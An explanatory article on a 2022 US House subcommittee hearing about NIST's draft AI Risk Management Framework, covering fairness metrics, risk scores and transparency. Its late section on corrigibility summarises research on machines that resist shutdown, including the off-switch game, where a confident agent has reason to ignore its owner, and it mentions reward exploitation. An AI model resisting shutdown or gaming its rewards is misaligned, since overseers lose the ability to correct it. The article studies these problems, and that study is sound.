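# The September 2022 House Science Subcommittee Hearing on Trustworthy AI

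## The hearing and the draft framework it examined

On September 29, 2022, the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Its main subject was the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing those risks. Congress had assigned the guide to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that measures technology and helps write standards but does not regulate. NIST had released a second draft six weeks before the hearing and planned to publish version 1.0 in January 2023.

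Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the session. Randy Feenstra, an Iowa Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The subcommittee heard and questioned its four witnesses in a little under two hours, according to the printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology explained the hearing's purpose beforehand in a charter, or briefing paper, titled *Trustworthy AI* (2022). It wanted to discuss tools, best practices and difficulties in designing, testing and deploying trustworthy AI. It also wanted to know what universities, companies and government were doing to make AI decisions easier to explain and to remove harmful bias, meaning a systematic skew in a system's results that harms some people or groups. One of its four guiding questions was how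 to get more organisations to think about risk at the earliest stages of development.

Elham Tabassi led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI and answered questions about the draft. Charles Isbell, dean of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), spoke as a machine-learning researcher and teacher. Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president at the US Chamber of Commerce, represented industry. Navrina Singh had founded Credo AI, a start-up that helps companies monitor and measure the risks of their AI systems. Nobody on the panel came from a civil-rights or consumer group, although much of the discussion concerned people whom AI systems assess for credit, housing or parole.

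### What Congress ordered from NIST

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the full Science Committee, led the bill with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. Congress included the bill in the annual defence act, Public Law 116-283, which became law on January 1, 2021. Under the framework provision, now in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, NIST's director, in collaboration with other public and private bodies, "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework "not later than 2 years after January 1, 2021".

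Congress set six requirements for the framework. It had to provide standards, guidelines and methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also had to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and include case studies of organisations using the framework. NIST had to align it with international standards where appropriate and draw on voluntary industry standards and best practices. The framework could not require anyone to use a particular technology product.

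Congress listed twelve aspects of trustworthy AI, from explainability to ethics, but left the definitions to NIST. At the hearing, Lucas called this a difficult task and asked Tabassi how NIST had reached its answer. She said that many definitions were in circulation and that NIST had used workshops, public comments and listening sessions to bring the participants as close to agreement as it could. The resulting list therefore reflects what a large group of interested parties would accept. It is a reasonable basis for a common vocabulary, but it is not based on experiments showing that a system with all the listed qualities deserves trust.

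Open drafting suits NIST because the agency has no enforcement powers. In her written testimony, *Trustworthy AI*, Tabassi (2022) argued that the process produces guidance that organisations trust and therefore use. She pointed to NIST's existing frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, which are also voluntary, and to its long history of testing technology, beginning with automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s.

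### Fourteen months of drafting

NIST began public work on the framework on July 29, 2021, with a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST (2021) first set August 19 as the deadline for responses, then extended it to September 15. Route Fifty's *NIST seeks input on AI risk management framework* (2021) quoted the agency's initial list of qualities: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and the mitigation of harmful bias and of harmful uses. By the second draft, NIST had added transparency and accountability to the characteristics and no longer listed "harmful uses" separately.

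A concept paper followed in December 2021 and a first full draft in March 2022. NIST held a workshop on the draft on March 29–31 and invited written comments until April 29 (NIST, 2022). The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), appeared on August 18. It came with a draft playbook, an online companion that suggests actions an organisation can take to reach the framework's goals.

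The playbook's guidance covered only two of the framework's four functions, Govern and Map, and a NIST spokesperson told FedScoop (2022) that the agency was still working on the other two. Members of Congress were therefore examining a text with no practical advice on measurement, the area where companies had the least established practice to follow.

Public comments on the second draft closed on September 29, the day of the hearing, so anyone who learned of the draft there had only hours to respond. NIST had printed the deadline on the draft, and the law firm Wiley reported three weeks later, in *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), that the period had ended then. A third workshop, on October 18–19, gave the public one more chance to raise objections before version 1.0.

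### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The second draft defines trustworthy AI as AI with seven characteristics. NIST called AI systems sociotechnical, meaning that their risks come from people and organisations as well as from the technology. Several of the characteristics make little sense without considering the people around the system.

A *valid and reliable* system gives correct results for as long as it is in use. NIST included robustness here, meaning that a system should keep performing well in varied circumstances and limit harm to people in situations its designers did not expect. Developers should publish the test data and test method along with any accuracy figure, since the figure means little without them. A *safe* system does not, under defined conditions, injure people physically or psychologically, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. Simulation,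 live monitoring and the ability to shut a system down all help make it safe.

The third characteristic is *fair – and bias is managed*. Fairness in the draft covers both equality and equity, and NIST offered no single test for it because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and uses. The agency sorted bias into systemic, computational and human kinds. It also warned that reducing bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system can make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities.

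A *secure* system prevents unauthorized people from reading, altering or blocking it. A *resilient* one recovers after an attack or an unexpected change, or at least loses function gradually. *Privacy-enhanced*, the last characteristic on the list, means that people can control information about themselves through anonymity, confidentiality and consent. The categories overlap, since an attacker who extracts personal records from a trained model breaches both security and privacy.

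The remaining two are easy to confuse. *Transparent and accountable* concerns what people can find out about a system and who is responsible when it goes wrong. That information includes the system's training data, its intended use, who decided to deploy it, and whether people are dealing with an AI. *Explainable and interpretable* concerns the system's output. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced a result, and an interpretation gives the result's meaning for the purpose at hand. In a lending system, an explanation would describe how the algorithm weighed an applicant's data, and an interpretation would help the loan officer understand what the score implies about repayment.

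NIST did not rank the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI or set a minimum score for any of them. It acknowledged tradeoffs among them and described several kinds of systems as undesirable, including those that are highly secure but unfair and those that are accurate but opaque. It left the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment in each case.

Chris McClean of the consulting firm Avanade objected to the list in comments he attached to NIST's draft. He wrote that people and organisations can be accountable but a system cannot. He also objected that the list mixes risks, such as harm to safety or privacy, with controls that reduce risks, such as transparency and security. The second objection matters more, because organisations that follow the framework are meant to measure all seven items and set priorities among the results.

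### Govern, map, measure, manage

An organisation applies the framework through four functions, which NIST divided into 19 categories and 60 subcategories in the second draft. Most subcategories describe a condition to reach but not how to reach it. One reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined." NIST defines risk conventionally in the draft, as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be.

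*Govern* covers the whole organisation. Its leaders start from the laws that bind them, their goals and how much risk they will accept. They write policies, name the people responsible for each kind of decision, train staff and partners, and build teams with varied backgrounds and disciplines. They also set up a way for outsiders to give feedback and plan for failures in suppliers' data or software. This gives the organisation a lasting structure in which senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

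With that structure in place, most users would turn to *Map*, which deals with one system at a time. The team considers the system's purpose, the setting in which it will run, its users and their expectations, and what can be learned from past incidents and affected people. It records the task the system performs and the limits of its knowledge. It compares the expected benefits and costs with the status quo, then estimates the likelihood and size of each good or bad effect. The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to proceed.

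If the organisation decides to proceed, it uses the *Measure* function to gather evidence about the risks identified in *Map*. The team selects metrics and tests the system before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions like those of real use. People who did not build the system take part in the assessment. NIST listed separate checks for validity, safety, security, privacy and environmental impact, among others, but for bias it asked organisations to evaluate only the computational kind. It also asked them to document every risk or characteristic they decide not to measure, which could help an outside reviewer see who made each decision and when. The function produces documented results and a way of tracking risks over time.

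In *Manage*, the organisation acts on those results, setting priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources. It chooses whether to reduce, avoid, share, transfer or accept each serious risk. It must have a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and a plan for monitoring, appeals and incidents after release. McClean expected difficulty at this stage because several of the characteristics have no common unit, which makes it hard to say whether a weak explanation is worse than a moderate privacy risk.

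NIST allowed organisations to perform the functions in any order once governance is in place, use only some of the subcategories, and repeat the cycle as circumstances change. It declined to set a general limit on acceptable risk, but said that where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the risk has been sufficiently reduced, which the organisation itself judges.

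### A cancer-screening tool as an example

Feenstra asked Tabassi how one framework could serve very different industries. He had just mentioned University of Iowa research on cancer screening, so she used screening as her example. She said a screening tool must first be accurate. She then asked whether it advantages or disadvantages certain demographic groups, whether it is brittle or open to attack, and whether someone could infer the training data, and so private medical facts, from the model. She also asked whether the tool, when it reports a cancer, can explain why in terms that suit a physician, a technician or a patient.

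Tabassi did not apply the four functions to the example, but the draft's tables make it possible to do so. Suppose a hospital wants to buy such a tool from an outside vendor. Under Govern, it names an executive responsible for the purchase, identifies the medical and privacy law that applies, and decides what to do if the vendor's software fails while in use.

Under Map, the hospital writes down what the tool is for, because flagging scans for a radiologist to read first is much less risky than clearing patients without a human reading their scans. The hospital also describes its own patients and compares them with the people whose scans trained the model. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology had given a similar example in its charter, noting that a diagnostic tool that learned from X-rays of younger patients may do poorly on older ones. The hospital then estimates the harm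 from each kind of error. A missed tumour delays treatment, while a false alarm frightens the patient and may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

Measure requires more than a single accuracy figure. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, a useless tool that reports "no cancer" for everyone is right 99.5% of the time but misses every case. The hospital needs the rates of missed cancers and false alarms for each group. It tests the tool on poor-quality and deliberately altered images to see how brittle it is, and checks whether an outsider with access to the model could work out whose records were used to train it. It also tests the tool's explanations with the people who will receive them. A physician might want to see which part of the image led to the result, while a patient needs to know what the finding means and what happens next.

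Suppose the tests show that the tool misses more cancers in patients over 70. Under Manage, the hospital could have a radiologist read all of those patients' scans, restrict the tool to younger patients, demand a better model from the vendor, or accept the difference and record its reasons. The draft contains no figure for the largest acceptable gap. On this question, Tabassi wrote in her testimony only that tolerance for error falls as the potential harm rises.

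The framework is just as open when two characteristics conflict. According to the charter, making an algorithm easier to explain had often made it less accurate, and in cancer screening a hospital would be reluctant to give up either. The framework gives the hospital an orderly way to notice the conflict, consult the people it affects and write down a choice, but two careful hospitals could both follow it and choose differently.

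### From the statute to version 1.0

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) kept the four functions and all seven characteristics. The table pairs each aspect that Congress named with the closest characteristic, and the numbers give the order in NIST's section headings.

| Statute | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, verification, robustness | 1. Valid and reliable | 1. Valid and reliable |
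| Safety | 2. Safe | 2. Safe |
| Fairness, bias | 3. Fair – and bias is managed | 7. Fair – with harmful bias managed |
| Security | 4. Secure and resilient | 3. Secure and resilient |
| Transparency | 5. Transparent and accountable | 4. Accountable and transparent |
| Explainability, interpretability | 6. Explainable and interpretable | 5. Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | 7. Privacy-enhanced | 6. Privacy-enhanced |
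| Ethics | No separate characteristic | No separate characteristic |

Fairness moved from third place to last, and "harmful" was added to its title. The new wording is more exact, since the second draft already acknowledged that bias is not always negative. The move down the list is weaker evidence that NIST changed its view, because NIST did not present the order as a ranking. The version 1.0 diagram does set two characteristics apart. "Valid and reliable" forms the base because it is a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The screening tool, for example, would not be trustworthy if it could not detect cancer, however private or well explained it was. "Accountable and transparent" runs alongside all the other characteristics because it relates to each of them.

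NIST also changed its definition of an AI system. The second draft referred to "human-defined objectives", but version 1.0 refers only to "objectives", which also covers systems whose goals no person has specified. The agency expanded its explanation of why AI risk is hard to measure, adding that experts had not agreed on robust, verifiable methods, that organisations can game or oversimplify a metric, and that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison. It also cautioned that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low. NIST has since begun revising version 1.0, according to a notice on *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), its web edition of the chapter on the characteristics.

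Whether NIST met its deadline depends on how one reads the law. The two-year period that began on January 1, 2021 ended on January 1, 2023, and arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry on a software-quality website, dates the release to January 26. If Congress wanted a finished framework by the deadline, NIST was 25 days late. But the law's wording required NIST to "work to develop" one within that time, and NIST had been doing so in public since July 2021. It had announced a target of January 2023 as early as the first draft. Tabassi told the subcommittee that the date was consistent with congressional direction, and no member disputed it.

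It is harder to see how NIST met the requirement for case studies. The second draft left them for outside contributors to supply "eventually" through a planned online resource centre, and the table of contents of version 1.0 has no section for them. Nobody could yet describe long experience with a framework that NIST had only just finished, but the first users still received version 1.0 without the worked examples that Congress had asked for.

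## Bias, fairness and transparency: how unfair results arise and are measured

The second draft called for organisations to manage harmful bias but gave no single test for it. NIST had already published a longer treatment in March 2022, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270), in which Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues explained the three kinds of bias that the draft lists.

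*Systemic* bias comes from institutions that disadvantage some groups, for instance through racial discrimination. *Computational* bias arises when the data do not represent the population. In its charter, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology gave the example of a face recognition system that will do poorly on darker-skinned faces because it learns mostly from light-skinned ones. *Human* bias lies in how people interpret information and fill in gaps. NIST gave the example of authorities who consider someone a more likely suspect because of the neighbourhood they live in.

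None of the three kinds of bias requires intent to discriminate, as Tabassi pointed out in her written testimony. She added that current remedies deal largely with computational bias, such as unrepresentative data, and overlook the other two. That is understandable, since a developer can add darker-skinned faces to a data set but cannot change how a bank or police force treated people in the past. The second draft's Measure function also focused on computational bias at the expense of the other two.

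### Risk scores and arrest records

Isbell used criminal risk scores to show how an institution's history gets into a system. The scores estimate a person's chance of offending again from facts such as age, employment and criminal record. Courts and parole boards use them to help set bail and decide whom to release. According to the Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, nearly every US state uses them at some stage. Isbell objected that users misunderstand what the scores predict. Nobody has a record of every crime, so the models learn from arrests and convictions. They therefore predict whether police will arrest a person again and a court will convict, not whether the person will commit another crime.

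Suppose prisons release 1,000 people into each of two districts, north and south, and 200 people (20%) in each commit another crime. Police patrol the north more heavily, so an offender has a 50% chance of arrest there and a 25% chance in the south. Police re-arrest 100 people in the north and 50 in the south. A model trained on these arrest records would estimate the risk of reoffending at 10% in the north and 5% in the south, although the actual rate is 20% in both.

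Isbell warned of a feedback loop, in which more arrests lead to more policing of the same area. Suppose the city divides its patrols in proportion to arrests, and the chance of arrest is proportional to the number of patrols. The north still has twice as many patrols as the south, so its offenders are still twice as likely to be arrested, and next year's measured rates are again 10% and 5%. The false two-to-one gap persists but does not grow. With equal rates of re-offending, it widens only if the north gets more than its proportional share of patrols. If four-fifths of the patrols go north, the chance of arrest becomes 60% in the north and 15% in the south, and the measured rates become 12% and 3%.

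Software that decides where to send police can create the same loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day the system draws a ball and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value rather than at half and half, and the average of that value is the starting split. If the urn starts with two balls for one area and one for the other, the first area will therefore get two-thirds of the patrols on average.

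Small real differences in crime rates make the feedback loop worse. Ensign and colleagues proved that with true crime rates of 10% and 11%, even proportional patrols eventually all go to the area with 11%. Officers find crime there slightly more often, and each discovery brings more patrols, which then find more crime. Residents' reports, which also come from areas without patrols, reduce the effect but do not remove it. Correcting the data before they reach the software allows it to learn the true rates. The model has only one officer and two areas, so it cannot show how large the problem is in a real city. But the officer in the model records every incident accurately, so careful record-keeping alone does not prevent the loop.

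### Two measures of fairness

Testing a system for bias requires deciding what should be equal. *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022) describes two main approaches. *Parity of performance* means a system is equally accurate for each group, as when face recognition detects Black women's faces as reliably as white men's. *Parity of outcomes* means a system gives a benefit to each group at the same rate, as when a hiring tool recommends the same proportion of Black women as white men.

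Singh applied parity of performance to a system that looks for cancer in scans. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so a good system will report it more often in women, and equal rates of diagnosis would be a sign of error. She suggested comparing the rate of missed cancers in each group, because telling patients with cancer that they are healthy can be fatal. When a phone recognises its owner's face, a false match matters more than a missed one, because it lets a stranger in.

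She chose parity of outcomes for loans because a loan is a benefit and she wanted different groups to receive it at roughly equal rates. She did not argue the point at length, but the risk scores suggest another reason for this choice. If past discrimination has distorted a lender's records, a model can match those records equally well for every group and still be unfair.

In one of Singh's real cases, a credit system gave a wife a much lower limit than her husband, although they had the same address and a joint household income. That case is fairly easy to judge, but it is harder to say what is fair when two groups actually repay at different rates.

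A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, 500 of whom would repay, and 1,000 in group B, 300 of whom would repay. In both groups, its model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. The error rates are the same for both groups, but the model approves 50% of group A and 34% of group B. The last column shows what happens if the lender raises group B's approval rate to match group A's.

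| | Group A | Group B | Group B with equal approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Approved and would repay | 450 | 270 | At most 300 |
| Approved and would not repay | 50 | 70 | At least 200 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| Approved share of those who would not repay | 10% | 10% | At least 29% |

Even if the lender approved all 300 people in group B who would repay, it would have to approve 200 who would not. Some of those borrowers would end up with debts they could not pay, so equal approvals can also hurt members of the group they are meant to help. The lender could instead cut group A's approvals to 34%. It would then refuse at least 160 (32%) of the 500 people in group A who would repay, compared with 10% in group B.

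### Why the measures conflict

The conflict does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the share of applicants who would repay. Suppose the model approves a share *t* of the applicants who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not. The group's approval rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is (*t* − *f*) times the difference in base rates. For the invented lender, that is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.16, the 16-point gap between approval rates of 50% and 34%.

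The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, which means that the model approves bad risks as readily as good ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank, where a third of experienced workers repay their mortgages on time but only a tenth of young workers do. The bank's model selects 30% of the good risks and 30% of the bad ones in each group, so it passes both tests but is no better than choosing at random. Greater accuracy does not help, because a perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, and the groups' approval rates would then differ by as much as their base rates.

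Different versions of parity of performance can also conflict with each other. Among the people whom the invented lender approves, 90% repay in group A but only 79% in group B, so an approval is weaker evidence of creditworthiness in group B even though the error rates match. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions that a fair score might meet:

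- A given score means the same probability in every group.
- People who will go on to do what the score predicts have the same average score in every group.
- People who will not do it also have the same average score in every group.

A mathematical proof shows that a score can meet all three fairness conditions only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. A score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as to algorithms.

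This helps explain a long dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and white defendants low-risk more often than Black ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of re-arrest for both groups, which can be true even when the error rates differ.

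The proofs take base rates as given, but the base rates a model uses may be wrong. In the two invented districts, people re-offend at the same rate, and the recorded base rates differ only because of policing. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on parity of outcomes. They also explain that this parity is practical to measure because an auditor can calculate approval rates without knowing who would have repaid. Comparing error rates requires a reliable record of actual outcomes, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

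### NIST's project on credit decisions

NIST planned to work out what managing bias means for one kind of decision, consumer credit. On August 18, 2022, the day the second draft appeared, NIST (2022) published a draft plan and invited comments until September 16. Vassilev (2022), in *Workshop Overview & Background*, wrote that merely calling for fairness in machine learning is "too general and leaves the practitioners confused". He explained that the work would start with credit because it is important to individuals and society. Tabassi told the subcommittee that hiring or school admissions might follow.

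NIST published its final plan, *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context*, in November 2022. The agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would recruit outside collaborators, build a trial system for credit decisions and publish a free practice guide. NIST planned to use Dioptra, its platform for testing machine-learning models and data sets, and to examine how bias and cybersecurity affect each other. The guide could have helped lenders choose between fairness measures, a choice the framework leaves to them.

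It is unclear what became of the project. In a post the following year, NIST still wrote of "starting with" consumer credit. NIST's web page on harmful bias, *AI Research* (2020, updated February 2025), calls Special Publication 1270 a "first step" and does not mention the credit work. In June 2026, the security guidance on NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* page included a cybersecurity profile for AI, finished work on attacks against machine learning, and a chatbot project. None of these concerns lending, but a bias project might not appear under security guidance.

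### Better data, a broader workforce and earlier ethics teaching

Isbell's first remedies were for data sets that contain too few members of a group for a model to recognise it. He said developers could collect more examples or add another learning program that looks for that group. He conceded that the extra program makes the system more complicated, and called for new computing theory to keep such systems manageable.

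Isbell also wanted a wider range of people to build AI. About 66% of tech workers were white, 20% were Asian and roughly 75% were men, he wrote. He argued that a narrow group builds products that affect everyone and often fails to notice what it has missed, though he did not accuse his colleagues of prejudice. Schools limit who can enter the field. Only 35% of the Georgia high schools with Advanced Placement (college-level) courses offered one in computer science. Georgia Tech's DataWorks programme offers another way in by training unemployed adults to clean and combine data sets. Isbell gave no evidence that more varied teams build less biased systems, so the size of any benefit remains unknown.

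Georgia Tech had required its computer science students to take an ethics course for about 30 years, but they usually left it until their last semester. In the printed hearing record, Isbell explained that students must now pass it before the year-long design classes of their third year. They also take it before the introductory courses in AI, machine learning and cybersecurity, so teachers of those courses can ask them directly about the consequences of what they build. When Stevens asked how he assessed whether this teaching worked, Isbell described the new order of courses but gave no measure of its results.

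### Transparency and its costs

Isbell emphasized transparency most. He wanted outsiders to be able to inspect an algorithm, find out what kind of data it learned from, and see a reason for each result. Experts in law or medicine could then check a system without a doctorate in computer science. Inspecting a risk score, for example, would show that it predicts re-arrest rather than re-offending. Fixing that problem would require data on people who re-offended without being arrested, which inspection would not provide.

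He acknowledged that transparency has drawbacks. Modern algorithms are too complex for people to inspect by hand, so inspectors need tools that put the details in a usable form. Researchers had also shown that more transparent systems are easier to hack. If an algorithm is a trade secret, transparency makes it easier to copy.

Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, asked how developers could make black-box systems, whose workings people cannot follow, more transparent without helping hackers. Isbell recommended starting with differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about a single person from a system's output. He said research on such protections was at an early stage and few deployed systems used them, largely because developers had little incentive. Differential privacy would protect the people in the training data but would not stop a rival from copying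 the model.

The charter named lower accuracy as another drawback, but the paper it cites in a footnote, Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Rudin distinguishes between explaining a black box afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model, and building a model that people can understand from the start. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

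One of Rudin's main examples was COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of them, most forms would contain at least one error. Rudin reported that a model with three rules, which considers only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. She had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms in that project differed in performance by no more than 1%, but being able to understand the results helped the team find faults in the data and make better predictions.

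The three-rule model also illustrates the limits of transparency. Rudin saw no clear way for a company to profit from it, because anyone can copy it. Isbell's objection applies to it as well as to COMPAS, because the accuracy of both is measured by how well they predict arrests, though a judge could at least see how little information the three-rule model uses.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises a rule Rudin later proposed, that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Her evidence is strongest for lending and parole, where the data are tables of meaningful facts. She acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep learning has brought large gains in performance. She thought developers could make image models somewhat interpretable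 without losing accuracy, but a hospital choosing a cancer-screening tool has less reason than a court to expect a simple model to perform as well as a black box.

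## Learning agents, general AI and artists' work: questions the draft left open

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who had chaired a House task force on AI in financial services for several years, asked the witnesses about systems that keep changing. A bias test on a lending model, for example, is only useful if the model behaves the same way afterwards. According to the House Science Committee's printed record, Foster said that AI behaviour was growing more complex much faster than people's ability to categorise and regulate it, and asked whether the discussion was "converging".

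Foster compared a simple classifier, which calculates credit scores from a fixed data set, with an interactive agent, which learns from other intelligent agents as it acts. The classifier's range of behaviour is enormous but finite, and the agent's is far larger. Foster did not see how anyone could explain what the agent would do in given circumstances. He said people can describe a child as learning fast and making many mistakes, but a regulator needs more detail than that.

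Isbell, whose research concerns agents that interact with people and other machines, answered that the discussion was not converging. He said the problems were "exponential" and the solutions "linear". A fixed classifier needs only one test for each kind of applicant, but an agent's response can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the agent meets one of 10 situations at each step, there are 100 possible histories after two steps and a million after six. A laboratory that can run a million tests can cover every six-step history, but it would need ten million to cover every seven-step history.

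Singh was more hopeful. She saw convergence beginning where people tied metrics and reporting requirements to a particular use. In the same example, if the agent's job limits it to three situations at each step, a million tests cover every 12-step history. The number of histories still grows exponentially, so a narrow context makes testing easier but doesn't disprove Isbell's point. Isbell also thought progress was possible, and mentioned recent work on fairness, accountability and education.

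Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether AI systems are unstable in the mathematical sense, meaning that a small change in input causes a large change in output. Isbell said some are. He was more concerned that researchers did not understand how the parameters they choose when building a system affect its behaviour, a subject he called "largely unexplored".

NIST acknowledged some of these difficulties in the second draft, where it wrote that risks can come from a system's interactions with other AI systems and wanted evaluators to watch for emergent properties. But the Map function has an organisation define the system's specific task, with classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples, which is hard to do for an agent that takes on new tasks after release. *AI RMF 1.0* added procedures for responding to "a previously unknown risk", but these help only once someone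 has noticed the risk.

### Sherman's question about general AI

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who joined the hearing as a guest of the subcommittee, asked about the second half of the century. He submitted *Engineered Intelligence*, an article he had written 22 years earlier about the creation of a successor species. He said that a new level of intelligence last appeared on Earth when our ancestors met the Neanderthals, and that the Neanderthals did badly.

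Sherman asked what researchers were doing to prevent or monitor general intelligence, self-awareness, and ambition or a survival instinct in machines. He thought humanity's successor would more likely be biological than electronic. He said that even the dumbest worm seems to care if someone tries to kill it, while the smartest computers do not care if someone unplugs them.

Tabassi replied that it was hard to say when or whether general AI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, would arrive. She saw that as a reason to work on foundational principles now. Sherman then asked whether anyone was researching a "governor", a built-in limit that would keep computers useful while preventing the three traits. Tabassi knew of no such work at NIST and could not speak for other institutions.

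Isbell said people discussed these questions all the time, but he knew of no large research agenda on preventing general intelligence, partly because "we have no idea how to get there from here". When Sherman pressed him about self-awareness and survival instinct, Isbell said researchers did not use those terms and worked on the simpler goal of preventing harm. Crenshaw and Singh did not answer. Sherman concluded that nobody seemed worried about the problems of the second half of the century.

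The charter also gave members little reason to worry. In it, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote that all AI in use was "narrow", meaning designed for a very specific set of tasks, and that general AI was "likely decades away". The committee cited no source for this forecast. Isbell had just told Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, that people tend to overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

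The charter did cover a simpler version of Sherman's concern, *misspecification*, in which a system's behaviour does not match its designer's intentions. The committee's example was YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which it said had directed users to extremist content because it was optimised for engagement. But the study cited in its footnote, *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021), found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right content. The concept is still useful because a system can pursue the wrong goal without self-awareness or any wish to survive.

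### Earlier research on systems that accept correction

Researchers had studied something close to Sherman's "governor" for years. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. If this is right, a computer could resist shutdown without caring about its life the way a worm seems to.

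In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to design a system that shuts down when someone presses a button and neither prevents nor encourages pressing it. One approach adjusts the system's rewards so that it expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button. But such a system has no reason to keep the button working. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

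Orseau and Armstrong (2016) obtained a more positive result in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They imagined a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outdoors than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it inside. The robot may learn from these interruptions that outdoor work brings little reward, and so stay indoors even in good weather. They proved that some common learning methods avoid this error or need only a small change to do so. The result concerns what a system learns from interruptions, and does not guarantee that a system able to plan ahead would not interfere with its off switch.

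*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a reason to accept shutdown because it is uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner stops it only when the action is bad, the average is 6, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

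This reason disappears if the owner makes too many mistakes or the robot is too confident. In the example, waiting is worth less than acting if she makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to 5%. A confident machine with a fallible owner would have a reason to ignore her, even though its only goal is to benefit her.

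These papers addressed the behaviour that worried Sherman most, a machine's resistance to being switched off. They dealt mainly with idealised agents rather than commercial systems, and they did not address self-awareness or try to prevent general intelligence. Isbell was therefore right that research on preventing general AI was not a large field. But Sherman had also asked how to get the benefits of AI without the dangers, and the witnesses could have told him about a small, active body of research on that question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had set out a practical agenda, which included stopping systems from exploiting flaws in their reward functions.

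### What had changed by late 2026

Four years after the hearing, the leading models were no longer "narrow". One model could write software, draft legal documents, analyse images and solve advanced mathematics problems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator, rated models by the length of the tasks they could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On mostly software tasks, the best model reached about an hour in March 2025, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models went well beyond that.

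The charter's forecast that general AI was still decades away could still prove correct if the term means AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost every kind of mental work. But systems short of that standard were already doing work that the charter's account of narrow AI did not cover.

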